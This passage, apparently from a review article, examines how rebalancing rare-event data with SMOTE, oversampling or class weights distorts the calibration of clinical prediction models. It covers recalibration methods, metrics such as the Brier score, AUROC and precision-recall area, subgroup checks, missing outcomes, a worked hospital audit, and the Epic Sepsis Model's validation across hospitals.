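Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested the formula after SMOTE. The paper uses five public datasets, only one of them clinical, and two kinds of tree ensemble (random forests and gradient boosting). It measures calibration error as the average gap between predicted risk and event frequency across ten ranges of risk. With gradient boosting, the error was 0.090 after SMOTE and 0.096 after SMOTE plus the formula, so the correction did not help. On an income dataset, it more than doubled the error,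 from 0.035 to 0.082.

Liu hypothesizes that the first condition fails because SMOTE creates artificial patients between real ones, so the events in the training data no longer have the same mix of characteristics as real events. A formula that uses only the class proportions can't correct for this.

The clinical results in *Tipping the Balance* suggest that the second condition fails too. After SMOTE, the boosted trees for death within 48 hours had an intercept of −0.36 instead of the expected −3.03. The formula would divide every patient's odds by about 21, making the risks far too low. It would also overcorrect after ordinary oversampling, which adds no synthetic patients but left the same model's intercept at −0.91. But with logistic regression, the intercepts after SMOTE were within about 0.05 of the expected value, so the formula would have corrected most of the average error. Whether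 the shortcut works therefore seems to depend on the type of model as well as on the use of SMOTE.

### Estimating the correction from data

A developer who can't rely on the formula can estimate the correction from a sample of patients that hasn't been rebalanced. There are three common ways to do this.

**Intercept-only recalibration** adds the same number to everyone's log-odds so that the predicted number of events matches the observed number, as FLIC does. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues did this with the original training data, and the median intercepts returned to between −0.07 and 0.03, except in the one setting where ordinary logistic regression had failed to converge. The method needs little data. For a rare event, the standard error of the added number is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of events, so 100 events are enough to estimate the correction to everyone's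 odds to within roughly 22%.

Carriero and colleagues found that recalibration often failed to correct the miscalibration caused by rebalancing, because adding the same number to every patient's predicted log-odds can't change the calibration slope. XGBoost trained on oversampled data had a slope of 0.25 before and after recalibration. At that slope, if one patient's predicted odds are 20 times another's, the actual odds are only about twice as high (20^0.25 = 2.1). The researchers also estimated the added number from the same patients they used to assess the models, which guarantees a perfect intercept and so makes recalibration look better than it would in practice.

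**Two-parameter recalibration**, also called logistic recalibration or Platt scaling, estimates both a and b in

corrected log-odds = a + b × predicted log-odds

This correction would pull the XGBoost predictions closer together as well as lowering them. Carriero and colleagues did not test it, so their conclusion that rebalancing can do lasting damage to calibration applies to the simpler method. The drop in AUROC from 0.82 to 0.76 in that case would remain, because the correction keeps the patients in the same order as long as b is positive.

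**Isotonic regression** does not assume a straight line. It sorts patients by predicted risk, merges neighbours into groups until the event frequency never falls from one group to the next, and uses each group's event frequency as the new predicted risk. This can correct any distortion that preserves the ranking, but it needs more events than the other two methods. If the 2,000 patients with the lowest predictions include no event, all of them get a predicted risk of exactly zero. Patients in the same group also get tied predictions, which can lower AUROC.

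Liu compared the last two methods after SMOTE. The table gives averages over the five datasets and both kinds of tree ensemble.

| Training data and correction | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.052 | 0.850 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.861 |
| Oversampling | 0.064 | 0.863 |
| Undersampling | 0.186 | 0.839 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.021 | 0.848 |
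| SMOTE, then isotonic regression | 0.025 | 0.846 |

After recalibration, the rebalanced models were even better calibrated than the untreated ones. But the experiment didn't test untreated models with the same recalibration, which is the most important comparison. Gradient boosting was poorly calibrated even without rebalancing, with an error of 0.082 compared with 0.023 for random forests, so part of the improvement probably isn't due to SMOTE. The gain in AUROC from SMOTE also disappeared after recalibration, partly because recalibration sets aside 30% of the training data to estimate the correction.

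Liu recommends class weights for developers who want good probabilities, because the weights hardly changed the calibration error. That advice may not apply to other models. The trees in the random forests could keep splitting until each final group contained a single class, and such a group predicts 0% or 100% whatever the weights. In logistic regression, however, class weights inflate the risks just as much as duplicating events does.

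The paper's explanation of the damage from undersampling is also doubtful. On a dataset of yeast genes with 34 positive examples among 2,417, undersampling left about 50 training examples and raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. A balanced random sample of the same size gave 0.397, so Liu attributes the error to the small sample rather than to undersampling itself. But a balanced random sample is also an undersampled dataset. A model that learned only the class proportions from balanced data would predict 50% for every gene and have an error of about 0.49, so the shift in proportions alone can explain the result. Separating the two effects would require a training sample of 50 examples with the original proportions.

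Recalibration can therefore repair most of the damage that rebalancing does to the risk estimates, but it requires setting aside some patients with the event whom the developer could otherwise have used for training. Being able to recalibrate is also not a reason to rebalance. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues say that doing both is worth the effort only if rebalancing improves discrimination.

### What published studies report

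Few developers who rebalance their data check the effect on the predicted risks. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* examined the full text of 110 randomly chosen applications of SMOTE and similar methods, with medicine as the largest field. Two reported calibration. Half (55) included the same model trained without rebalancing, and nine compared rebalancing with class weights or a tuned threshold. In 46, the researchers tested their models on data they had also resampled, which is the error that the urology figures suggest. None evaluated a model prospectively.

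Many researchers still regard leaving imbalanced data uncorrected as an omission. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a review of machine-learning models for surgical patients, calls imbalance a pervasive challenge and counts 131 studies in which the rarer outcome affected fewer than 20% of patients. It notes that 57% of the imbalanced studies did not correct for the imbalance. Judging by the evidence from logistic regression, leaving the data uncorrected may have been the better choice in many of those studies.

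TRIPOD+AI is the 2024 reporting guideline for clinical prediction models. According to *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, under its item 13, researchers who used a method for class imbalance should state why and how they did so and report any recalibration afterwards. Readers can then calculate the expected shift in predicted risk and see whether it was corrected. The guideline doesn't require a comparison with an untreated model, which is the only way to find out whether rebalancing was worthwhile. The review's own checklist for studies of new SMOTE methods includes that comparison, a comparison with class weights or a moved threshold, and a calibration measure whenever the probabilities will be used.

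### What would settle the dispute for complex models

The question is largely settled for logistic regression. For flexible models, it is still unclear whether rebalancing improves how well they rank patients when the developer has tuned the model without rebalancing just as carefully. *Resampling methods for class imbalance in clinical prediction models* is a protocol for a review that will pool results from studies published between 2009 and 2024, covering outcomes that affect fewer than 30% of patients. The review will test whether the benefit depends on the type of model, the sample size, the number of predictors and the degree of imbalance. It could show where gains cluster, but it can only use what the original studies measured, and few of them measured calibration. In published datasets, rare outcomes also tend to come with few events, so the effects of imbalance will be hard to separate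 from the effects of having few events.

An experiment could separate the effect of imbalance from the effect of having too few events. Using a large collection of health records, researchers could train the same network on 1,000 events with 1,000, 9,000 and 99,000 non-events, then repeat this with 100 events at the same three event fractions. If imbalance itself is harmful, adding non-events should lower AUROC even with 1,000 events, and rebalancing should restore it. If the problem is too few events, AUROC should depend mainly on the number of events, and adding non-events should not lower it.

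To compare the untreated and rebalanced models fairly, researchers would need to tune them equally, recalibrate them in the same way on the same separate patients, and test them on patients with the original class proportions. They should measure AUROC, calibration slope and net benefit at a threshold based on harms. They should also test class weights and milder ratios, because *Tipping the Balance* examined only resampling to full balance. Training some of the networks to convergence and stopping others early would show whether any advantage of rebalancing lasts through training. Experiments by Zhao and Thrampoulidis suggest it may not.

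## Which checks reveal an overconfident or biased prediction?

When events are rare, nearly all patients in a test set are at low risk, so they dominate any score averaged over all patients. A model can be badly wrong about the few patients it flags and still do well on most of the usual measures.

### Good scores with a sixfold error

Suppose a developer changes the calibrated three-group model only by raising the predicted risk to 60% for a random 100 of the 5,000 patients whose risk is 10%. The model now predicts 60 events among those 100 patients, but only ten occur.

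| Measure | Calibrated model | With the 100 wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 99.00% | 98.92% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.05 percentage points |
| Brier score | 0.0094 | 0.0097 |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | −0.05 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.92 |

A doctor who acted on a predicted risk of 60% would be using an estimate six times too high, yet few readers would worry about any figure in the right-hand column.

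The expected calibration error averages the gap between predicted risk and event frequency across ranges of risk, weighting each range by its number of patients. The 100 patients are a thousandth of the data, so their gap of 50 percentage points adds only 0.05 percentage points. Dividing the patients into ten equal groups also hides the error, even when every group is checked, because the top tenth combines the 100 patients with 9,900 others. The average prediction in that group is 6.5%, and the event frequency is 6.0%.

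This measure also depends on the size of the test set. In every group, the event frequency differs slightly from the prediction by chance, and these gaps can't cancel because the formula uses only their size. The perfectly calibrated model would have a calculated average error of about 0.4 percentage points in a test set of 1,000 patients and 0.04 in one of 100,000. The error in the smaller set is eight times the error that the 100 wrong predictions cause. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) found that only two of the metrics it tested kept a consistent value as the amount of data changed. One was the square root of the Brier score, which has other problems.

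The expected Brier score rises by the average squared error in predicted risk across all patients. Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, repeats an example in which a patient's true risk is 10%. A prediction of 0% has an expected score of 0.100 and a prediction of 25% has 0.1125, so the model that rules the event out gets the better (lower) score. For rare events, nearly all errors in the low-risk range are very small when squared, even if the prediction is a tenth of the true risk.

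A low Brier score also means little unless it is compared with the score for giving everyone the average risk, which is π(1 − π) for an event fraction of π. At 1% this is 0.0099. (Van Calster and colleagues print 0.09, which is the value for 10%.) In *Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure*, a study from Vietnam, the best model had a Brier score of 0.085. This was slightly worse than the 0.083 that a constant prediction would have scored, given that 9.1% of the test patients died. The calibration intercepts of the study's models ran from −1.00 to −1.91, so the models overstated the odds of death by a factor of about three to seven. The study's explanation is aggressive correction for class imbalance. The test set had only 13 deaths, but the standard error of the intercepts is roughly 0.3, so chance is unlikely to explain values that low.

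The scaled Brier score is 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the constant prediction's. Adding the 100 wrong predictions lowers it from 0.047 to 0.022, which makes the problem easier to see than the raw score does. But the scaled score alone doesn't show whether a model is miscalibrated or just ranks patients less well.

### Why a perfect model gives cases low risks

Many claims that models underestimate rare events are based on the low predicted risks of patients who had the event. A short derivation shows what risks a perfectly calibrated model would predict for these patients.

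Let p be a patient's predicted risk and y the outcome, coded 1 for an event and 0 otherwise. The average predicted risk among patients with the event is

E[p × y] / E[y]

The denominator is the event fraction, π. If the model is calibrated, a share p of the patients who get the prediction p have the event, so E[p × y] equals E[p²]. A calibrated model's average prediction is π, so E[p²] = π² + Var(p). Dividing by π gives

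average predicted risk among patients with the event = π + Var(p) / π

With π = 1% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points in predicted risk, patients who have the event get an average prediction of 0.01 + 0.0009 / 0.01, or 10%. Patients without the event get an average of about 0.9%. The model separates the two groups well, and each prediction matches the event frequency among patients who receive it, but patients who have the event were given, on average, a 90% chance of avoiding it.

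For the average predicted risk among cases to reach 50%, the predictions would need a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. The maximum for any calibrated model at this event fraction is just under 10 points, and reaching it requires predicting every outcome with certainty. So a low average among cases mostly reflects how hard the event is to predict. Van Calster and colleagues recommend plotting the predicted risks separately for patients with and without the event. The plot is useful for seeing how much the two groups overlap, but a reader who expects the cases to lie near 100% will mistake an unbiased model for a biased one.

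### The Brier score split by outcome

Wallace and Dahabreh reported that predicted probabilities for the rare class are too low "despite ostensibly good overall calibration". A perfectly calibrated model would show the same combination if the evidence for low probabilities comes only from patients who had the event. Their later work measures the problem with a Brier score for each class. *Impact of class imbalance on chest x-ray classifiers* (2021) gives the formulas:

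score for events = average of (1 − p)² among patients with the event

score for non-events = average of p² among patients without it

That study splits the score for a sensible reason. When one image in 100 is positive, a dummy model that outputs zero for everyone gets a Brier score of only 0.01, but the class-specific scores show that it fails on the positive images. The problem arises when researchers give the two scores equal weight by adding or averaging them. The table does this for the running example.

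| Model | Score for events | Score for non-events | Average of the two | Ordinary Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.892 | 0.0005 | 0.446 | 0.009 |
| Trained on balanced classes | 0.165 | 0.136 | 0.151 | 0.137 |
| Everyone at 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A model that gives every patient a risk of 50% scores better than the calibrated model on the balanced Brier score, because averaging the classes equally gives the Brier score a model would have in a population where half the patients have the event. Balanced training produces the best predictions for that population, but they are far too high for the real population.

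Prati and Johari (2026) prove in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* that, among measures of this type, the ones that stay the same when the event fraction changes are exactly those that depend only on the two class-specific errors. They describe these errors as the calibration counterparts of recall and specificity. This stability is useful for comparing datasets, but it makes the errors unsuitable as a test of calibration. If a calibrated model moves from a clinic where 1% of patients have the event to one where 20% do, and each class otherwise looks the same, its predicted risks become much too low but its class-specific errors don't change.

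The derivation supports van den Goorbergh and colleagues' objection that a lower score among patients who had the event shows only that the predictions for them are closer to 1. It doesn't prove that every model Wallace and Dahabreh tested was calibrated, but the class-specific score can't show whether they were, because it groups patients by what happened later.

A model can have a better Brier score for the rare class and still overestimate that class's probability. *Reviving Threshold-Moving* (2016) compared ensembles trained on rebalanced data with ensembles that kept the original data and moved the decision threshold. The rebalanced ensembles had significantly better Brier scores for the rare class, but their calibration plots showed that they overestimated its probability. The threshold-moving ensembles were close to perfectly calibrated on 21 of 36 datasets. The paper notes that the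 rare-class score would be zero, the best possible value, if every prediction were 1, and advises caution. The journal version, *A simple plug-in bagging ensemble based on threshold-moving*, still recommends the stratified Brier score, which is computed separately for each class, for imbalanced data because it allows "any miscalibration of the minority classes to be spotted".

In *A weighted-likelihood framework for class imbalance in Bayesian prediction models* (2025), weighting worsened the ordinary Brier score on simulated data from 0.09 to 0.18 and improved the balanced one from 0.28 to 0.17. The paper treats the balanced score as the more appropriate measure and concludes that the weighted model performs much better. But 13% of the simulated cases belonged to the rarer class, so predicting a 13% risk for every case would have given an ordinary score of 0.11, which is better than the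 weighted model's 0.18.

*Towards a data-driven system for personalized cervical cancer risk stratification* infers that its six models are strongly biased towards the normal state because they scored between 0.02 and 0.08 for women whose true state was normal and between 0.70 and 0.86 for women with high-grade changes. The models may be biased, but a calibrated model of a rare condition would produce a similar gap, so the gap alone doesn't show bias.

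### AUROC or precision-recall area?

Researchers also disagree about which measure of ranking to use. Some object that AUROC can look excellent when a model is of little use for identifying patients with the outcome. In *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, which used data from more than 17,000 patients in hospital with COVID-19, a model of who would need dialysis had an AUROC of 0.928 but a sensitivity of 0.372, so it missed nearly two-thirds of the patients who needed it. *Benchmarking Open-Source Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Biomarker Prediction* reports AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.74 for a tumour marker present in 21% of slides, but sensitivity at the default threshold was only 7% to 8%. The precision-recall area was 0.41 to 0.45, against 0.21 for guessing. According to the paper, the precision-recall area is easier to interpret because its value for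 guessing equals the event fraction, and it responds more to better detection of the rarer class.

However, a low sensitivity may call for a lower threshold, and it doesn't show that the AUROC was wrong, because sensitivity depends on the threshold. Van Calster and colleagues, in guidance later published as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), see no grounds for calling AUROC misleading when events are rare. They criticize the area under the precision-recall curve because it leaves out true negatives, which matter in medicine because each one is a patient spared treatment, and because it changes with the event fraction. In the running example, this area is 0.064. If the event fraction rose to 10% and the model ranked patients with events against those without exactly as before, the area would be 0.39, while the AUROC would stay at 0.83.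 In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (2024), Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues also conclude from simulations and a real case that the ROC curve is robust to imbalance.

*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows how the two measures differ. Both can be calculated by setting the threshold at the predicted risk of each patient with the event in turn and finding the false positive rate, which is the share of patients without the event who are above the threshold. AUROC is 1 minus the average of these rates. For AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, each rate is divided by the proportion of all patients above the threshold before averaging. False positives near the top of the ranking therefore count for more in AUPRC, because few patients are above a high threshold.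 In the running example, a false positive rate at the threshold that flags 5% of patients gets four times the weight of the same rate at the threshold that flags 20%.

McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve should depend on which mistakes matter most, not on class imbalance. They recommend AUROC for screening, where the worst mistake is giving a true case a low score. The precision-recall area suits tasks such as picking a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests. A search of 1.5 million papers found 424 claiming that the precision-recall area is better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

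Optimising the area under the precision-recall curve can also disadvantage patient groups in which the event is rarer. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with event fractions of 5% and 1% and repeatedly chose the change in ranking that most improved the overall score. When they optimised AUROC, ranking improved in both groups. When they optimised the precision-recall area, ranking improved mainly in the 5% group, and in the more realistic version of the experiment it got worse in the 1% group. On four real datasets, results were mixed where the groups had similar event fractions, but the effect grew as the difference in event fractions increased.

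The argument hardly matters for detecting overconfidence, because both measures use only the order of the predictions. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every risk from their ovarian cancer model by 100 would change neither measure.

### Calibration curves, with the events counted

The most informative check is a calibration curve. The analyst fits a flexible curve, such as a spline or a local average, that relates the outcome to the log-odds of the predicted risk in patients the model has not seen. The curve shows how often the event occurs at each predicted risk. Van Calster and colleagues regard calibration plots with confidence intervals as the key tool. They discourage the older Hosmer–Lemeshow test, because a poorly calibrated model can pass it when the sample is small, and a model with only a trivial error can fail it when the sample is very large. The test also doesn't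 show whether the predicted risks are too high or too low.

When events are rare, a calibration plot needs a logarithmic axis or an enlarged view of the low risks, because 95% of the three-group model's patients would fall in the bottom 2% of an ordinary plot from 0% to 100%. It also needs counts of patients and events along the axis, since the width of the interval around the curve depends mainly on the number of events nearby.

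| Patients with a predicted risk near 10% | Events | 95% interval for the event frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 3% to 22% |
| 500 | 50 | 8% to 13% |
| 5,000 | 500 | 9% to 11% |

With five events, the data can't show whether a predicted risk of 10% is correct or the true risk is 5% or 20%. A smooth line through such a region mostly reflects the analyst's choice of smoothing. In the example with 100 wrong predictions, ten events among 100 patients give an interval of about 5% to 18%, which rules out the predicted 60%. A test set of 5,000 would contain only about five such patients, and one event among five is compatible with any risk from 1% to 72%, so the error would go unnoticed.

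The intercept and slope need fewer events than the full curve because they summarise it in two numbers. They can miss an error confined to a few patients, as the intercept of −0.05 and slope of 0.92 in the first table show. Both are also imprecise when the test set has few events. With 20 events, the 95% interval for a perfectly calibrated three-group model would extend about 0.45 either side of its intercept and 0.3 either side of its slope, so a slope of 0.75 would be weak evidence of overconfidence. With 1,000 events, the margin for the slope is about 0.04.

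### How one patient's risk changes when the model is refitted

A calibration curve checks predictions across groups of patients, so it can't show how much one patient's prediction would change if the model were trained on a different sample. Richard Riley and Gary Collins, who both worked on the heart attack comparison with 40,830 and 500 patients, have proposed a plot that shows this.

1. Draw patients at random, with replacement, from the development data until the new sample is as large as the original.
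2. Repeat every step of model building on the new sample, including the choice of predictors, tuning and any rebalancing.
3. Use the refitted model to predict the risk of each original patient.
4. Do this several hundred times, then plot each patient's original prediction on the horizontal axis and all the refitted ones above it.

The more unstable the model, the more widely the points scatter around the diagonal. In the running example with a hundredth of the data, the 10% risk comes from five events among 50 patients. About 95% of the refitted risks for such a patient would lie between 2% and 18%. One refitted model in nine would put the patient below the 5% treatment threshold, whereas almost none would with the full data.

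Step 2 is easy to get wrong when events are scarce. If a developer duplicates the events before resampling, nearly every sample will contain copies of the same patients, and the band will be too narrow. Even a correct plot measures only sampling variation, so a stable model can still be wrong. The model that gives everyone a risk of 1% is almost perfectly stable. A model trained on an unrepresentative set of patients could also be stable, because every resample would have the same flaw.

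### Are the confident predictions right?

If a model reports a spread around each predicted risk, an analyst can compare the spreads of right and wrong predictions, as Li and colleagues did, but only among patients with similar predicted risks. For example, the analyst could take everyone with a predicted risk of 8% to 12%, split them into narrow-spread and wide-spread halves, and check that about 10% of each half have the event. Reliably distinguishing event frequencies of 5% and 15% takes a few hundred patients in each half.

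Their other check, accuracy above a given level of confidence, works for a rare event only if the analyst reports it separately for each predicted label. In the example with 100 wrong predictions, the labels are right for 98.92% of all patients but for only 10% of those labelled "event", although the model gave that label a probability of 60%.

Comparing the models separately for patients who had the event and those who did not is misleading. The faulty model correctly labels 1% of the patients who had the event, and the calibrated model correctly labels none of them at a threshold of 0.5, so the faulty model appears better for the rarer class.

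### Patient groups with few events

A calibration curve for the whole population can hide opposite errors in different groups. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for 5,000 patients, 500 of whom belong to an ethnic minority. If 100 of those 500 (20%) and 400 of the other 4,500 (8.9%) have the event, the overall frequency is 10%. The curve then shows perfect calibration at that predicted risk, even though the minority's risk is twice the prediction.

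An analyst can check calibration in each group by plotting a separate curve, or at least by calculating a separate ratio of observed to expected events. Van Calster and colleagues plot calibration by menopausal status. Sampling error grows quickly as groups get smaller. If a model predicts 40 events in a group and 50 occur, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.93 to 1.65, which includes 1, the value for perfect calibration. With ten times as many patients, it would run from 1.14 to 1.36. A group needs roughly 100 events before the ratio is accurate to within 20%. An analyst who checks 20 groups should also expect about one of the 95% intervals to exclude 1 by chance, even if the model is perfectly calibrated in every group.

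Some developers try to correct the problem during training. The double-prioritised method builds a separate model for each group of concern, such as an ethnic group or age band, and adds copies of the patients in that group who had the event. This can raise sensitivity in the group, but it also inflates the predicted risks. If each of the group's events appears ten times in the training data and the model can identify the group, a true risk of 5% becomes a predicted risk of about 34%. Lowering the original model's threshold for that group might have found the same patients. A fair test would recalibrate both the original and the group-specific model within the group and compare their AUROCs, but the group may have too few events for this.

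Smith, Donelan and colleagues (2026), in *The prediction of all-cause mortality in end-stage kidney disease patients*, applied SMOTE separately within each racial and ethnic group in data from 108,975 American patients. More than half of the patients died during about six years of follow-up, so SMOTE created synthetic survivors. For boosted trees, sensitivity to death fell by 2.7% and specificity rose by 6.2%, and nearly every group showed the same trade-off. A higher threshold for predicting death would produce the same pattern. Smith and colleagues conclude that SMOTE did not improve performance in the groups.

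Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, corrects predictions after training. It requires predicted risks to match event frequencies at every risk level in each of many groups, which may overlap. The algorithm finds a group and risk level where the average prediction differs from the observed frequency by more than a set tolerance, moves those predictions towards the observed frequency, and repeats until it finds no more.

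When events are rare, a tolerance of one percentage point would let a model pass even if it gave a risk of zero to a group whose true risk is 0.9%. Setting the tolerance as a fraction of the risk avoids this but requires far more data. Ten groups and five risk levels make 50 combinations if the groups don't overlap, so 1,000 events would average 20 per combination, enough to estimate a frequency to within about 45%. Two or three combinations would look wrong by chance, and the algorithm could change predictions that were already right. Moving each group's correction part of the way towards the overall correction makes this less likely but leaves some real errors in place.

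### Events missing from the record

All of these checks compare predictions with recorded outcomes. The health record shows no event if a patient has a heart attack in another city, dies at home after leaving hospital, or has undiagnosed diabetes.

Suppose the record captures 70% of events at every level of risk. A model trained on it will learn risks of 7%, 1.4% and 0.175% for the three groups whose true risks are 10%, 2% and 0.25%, so all of its predictions will be 30% too low. Test patients from the same record will have recorded events at the same rates the model learned, so the calibration intercept will be 0 and the slope will be 1. The model will also pass the instability plot and the check of confident labels.

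Uneven recording does more harm. Two groups might both have a true risk of 10%, but the record captures 90% of events in the group with good access to care and only 50% in the group with poor access. The recorded frequencies would then be 9% and 5%. A model that correctly predicted 10% for both groups would appear to overestimate the second group's risk by a factor of two, and calibration by group or multicalibration would halve that correct prediction. Patients who already get less care would then be less likely to reach the treatment threshold.

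Only information from outside the record can reveal a diagnosis missing from it. Researchers can link the record to death registers, insurance claims or other hospitals' files. Li and colleagues, for example, used primary-care records linked to hospital data. They also required patients without the disease to have more than six months of later records. This excludes people who left the practice before a diagnosis could appear, but it doesn't identify patients whose disease no doctor looked for.

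Another option is to review a sample of patients whose record shows no event. A random sample is inefficient. With 70% capture in the running example, 300 of the 99,300 apparent non-events are really events, so a review of 1,000 patients would find about three. In the highest-risk group, 150 of the 4,650 apparent non-events are really events, so a review of 1,000 would find about 32. Reviewers can therefore sample high-risk patients more heavily, provided they still include some patients from the other groups and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

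### An audit of one model

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 50,000 of its own patients, 500 of whom have the event. The AUROC is 0.83, the accuracy is 99% and the Brier score is 0.0096. The predicted risks add up to 500, so the calibration intercept is 0. The developers supply a 95% interval with every prediction. For patients with a predicted risk of 15%, this interval runs from 14% to 16%.

The hospital first checks that the recorded outcomes are complete, because the other checks are unreliable if they aren't. Two doctors review 300 randomly chosen high-risk patients with no recorded event and find no missed events, which suggests that at most about 1% of such patients had one. The hospital then compares predictions with outcomes in each range of risk.

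| Predicted risk | Patients | Events predicted | Events observed | Event frequency (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2,500 | 374 | 250 | 10% (8.9% to 11.2%) |
| 1.4% | 7,500 | 102 | 150 | 2.0% (1.7% to 2.3%) |
| 0.06% | 40,000 | 24 | 100 | 0.25% (0.20% to 0.30%) |

The model overestimates risk in the top group. Even if 1% of the 2,250 apparent non-events there were missed events, the frequency would rise only to 10.9%, still well below the predicted 15%. The model underestimates risk in the other two groups, and counting any events missing from their records would make the underestimate larger. The errors cancel in the total, so the intercept is 0, but the slope is 0.67.

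The model predicted 24 events among patients who had 100, which is evidence that it underestimates their risk. The average predicted risk among all 500 patients with the event, about 8%, is not evidence of underestimation, because a calibrated model would have given them an average of only 5.7%. Judging by this average would favor a model that underestimates risk for half of these patients over one that estimates everyone's risk correctly.

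The consequences depend on the threshold. At 5%, the clinic correctly treats the top group. At 12%, it still treats all 2,500 patients in that group, although their true risk is only 10%. The net benefit is then 250 − 2,250 × (0.12 / 0.88), or about −57, so the clinic would do better to treat nobody.

Two-parameter recalibration on separate patients brings the three risks back to about 10%, 2% and 0.25%. The same correction changes the developers' interval for the top group to roughly 9.5% to 10.5%. This interval now contains the observed frequency, so the hospital might be tempted to stop checking.

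But the model was trained on only 1,000 patients, ten of whom had the event. When the developers repeat the whole procedure on 500 resamples, including the recalibration, the refitted risks for a typical patient in the top group range from 2% to 18%. The 10% is right on average for the group, but the interval around it is far too narrow for any one patient, and recalibration can't fix that. The hospital can report the wider range, or the developers can collect data on more patients who had the event and retrain the model.

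## Do the findings hold in other hospitals and for large pretrained models?

The hospital in that audit could correct its model because it had outcomes for 50,000 of its own patients. Most of the studies described so far tested models on patients from the same source as the training data, so they can't show what happens when another hospital adopts the model. The event may be more or less common there, the patients may be different, and staff may record things differently.

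### One model in three new hospitals

Suppose three hospitals adopt the calibrated three-group model from the running example. At the first, the event is three times as common, but patients with the event have the same mix of records as before, and so do patients without it. Every patient's true odds are then about three times the predicted odds, so updating the intercept by adding 1.1 to every patient's log-odds corrects all the predictions.

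The second hospital is a referral centre that sees only patients from the two higher-risk groups. The event fraction rises from 1% to 4%, but a patient with a given record has the same risk as before, so the predictions are still right. AUROC falls from 0.83 to 0.70 because the hospital doesn't see the low-risk patients, who were the easiest to tell apart from patients with events. An analyst who noticed only the higher event fraction and corrected for it with the class-proportion formula would change a correct predicted risk of 10% to 31%. The analyst has to compare predicted with observed events to find out whether the model needs an update.

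At the third hospital, doctors fail to record a key diagnosis for half of the top group, so the model gives those 2,500 patients a risk of 0.25% instead of 10%. It predicts 756 events in total, but 1,000 occur. An intercept update corrects the total by raising everyone's predicted odds by about a third. This makes the predicted risks too high for the top and middle groups, where they had been right, and leaves them too low for the bottom group.

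| New hospital | Event fraction | AUROC | Calibration intercept | Top group after update: predicted / observed | Bottom group after update: predicted / observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event more common | 3% | 0.83 | 1.1 | 25% / 25% | 0.76% / 0.76% |
| Referral centre | 4% | 0.70 | 0 | 10% / 10% | no such patients |
| Missing diagnoses | 1% | 0.70 | 0.3 | 13% / 10% | 0.33% / 0.55% |

Two-parameter recalibration can't fix the predictions at the third hospital either. A quarter of its events now occur among more than 80,000 patients with the same low predicted risk, and only better records or additional inputs would distinguish the patients who have events from the rest.

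### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which sells health-record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model was a penalised logistic regression that gave each patient a new score every 15 minutes.

In 2021, a University of Michigan team published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). The AUROC was 0.63 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.64). At an alert threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only 183 of the cases it caught involved patients who had not received timely antibiotics.

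The model flagged 33% of hospitalisations with sepsis and 17% of those without. Only about 12% of its alerts were right, or one in eight, largely because the event fraction was low. If half of the hospitalisations had involved sepsis and the model's error rates had stayed the same, 66% of its alerts would have been right. The share of sepsis cases it missed and its low AUROC do not depend on the event fraction. Recalibration would not improve how the model ranks patients.

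Part of the disagreement with Epic's own results was about how to define sepsis. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the university's health policy institute (IHPI), quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis relied on billing codes and was imprecise. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) adds that the model used antibiotics as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the model may partly have been detecting their suspicion. An intercept update could change how many cases such a model predicts, but not which patients it ranks as highest risk.

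Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several conditions and more cancer patients. This resembles the example of the referral centre, where discrimination fell because fewer patients were obviously at low risk.

### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, based on boosted trees. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that this version was trained using Sepsis-3, a clinical definition of sepsis, and that hospitals can train it on their own data. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

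Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 hospital encounters, 7,401 of them with sepsis, at four health systems that had each tuned it to local data. They compared the health systems at the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases in each.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
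| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC (95% intervals extend no more than 0.01 either way) | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False alarms among patients without sepsis | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

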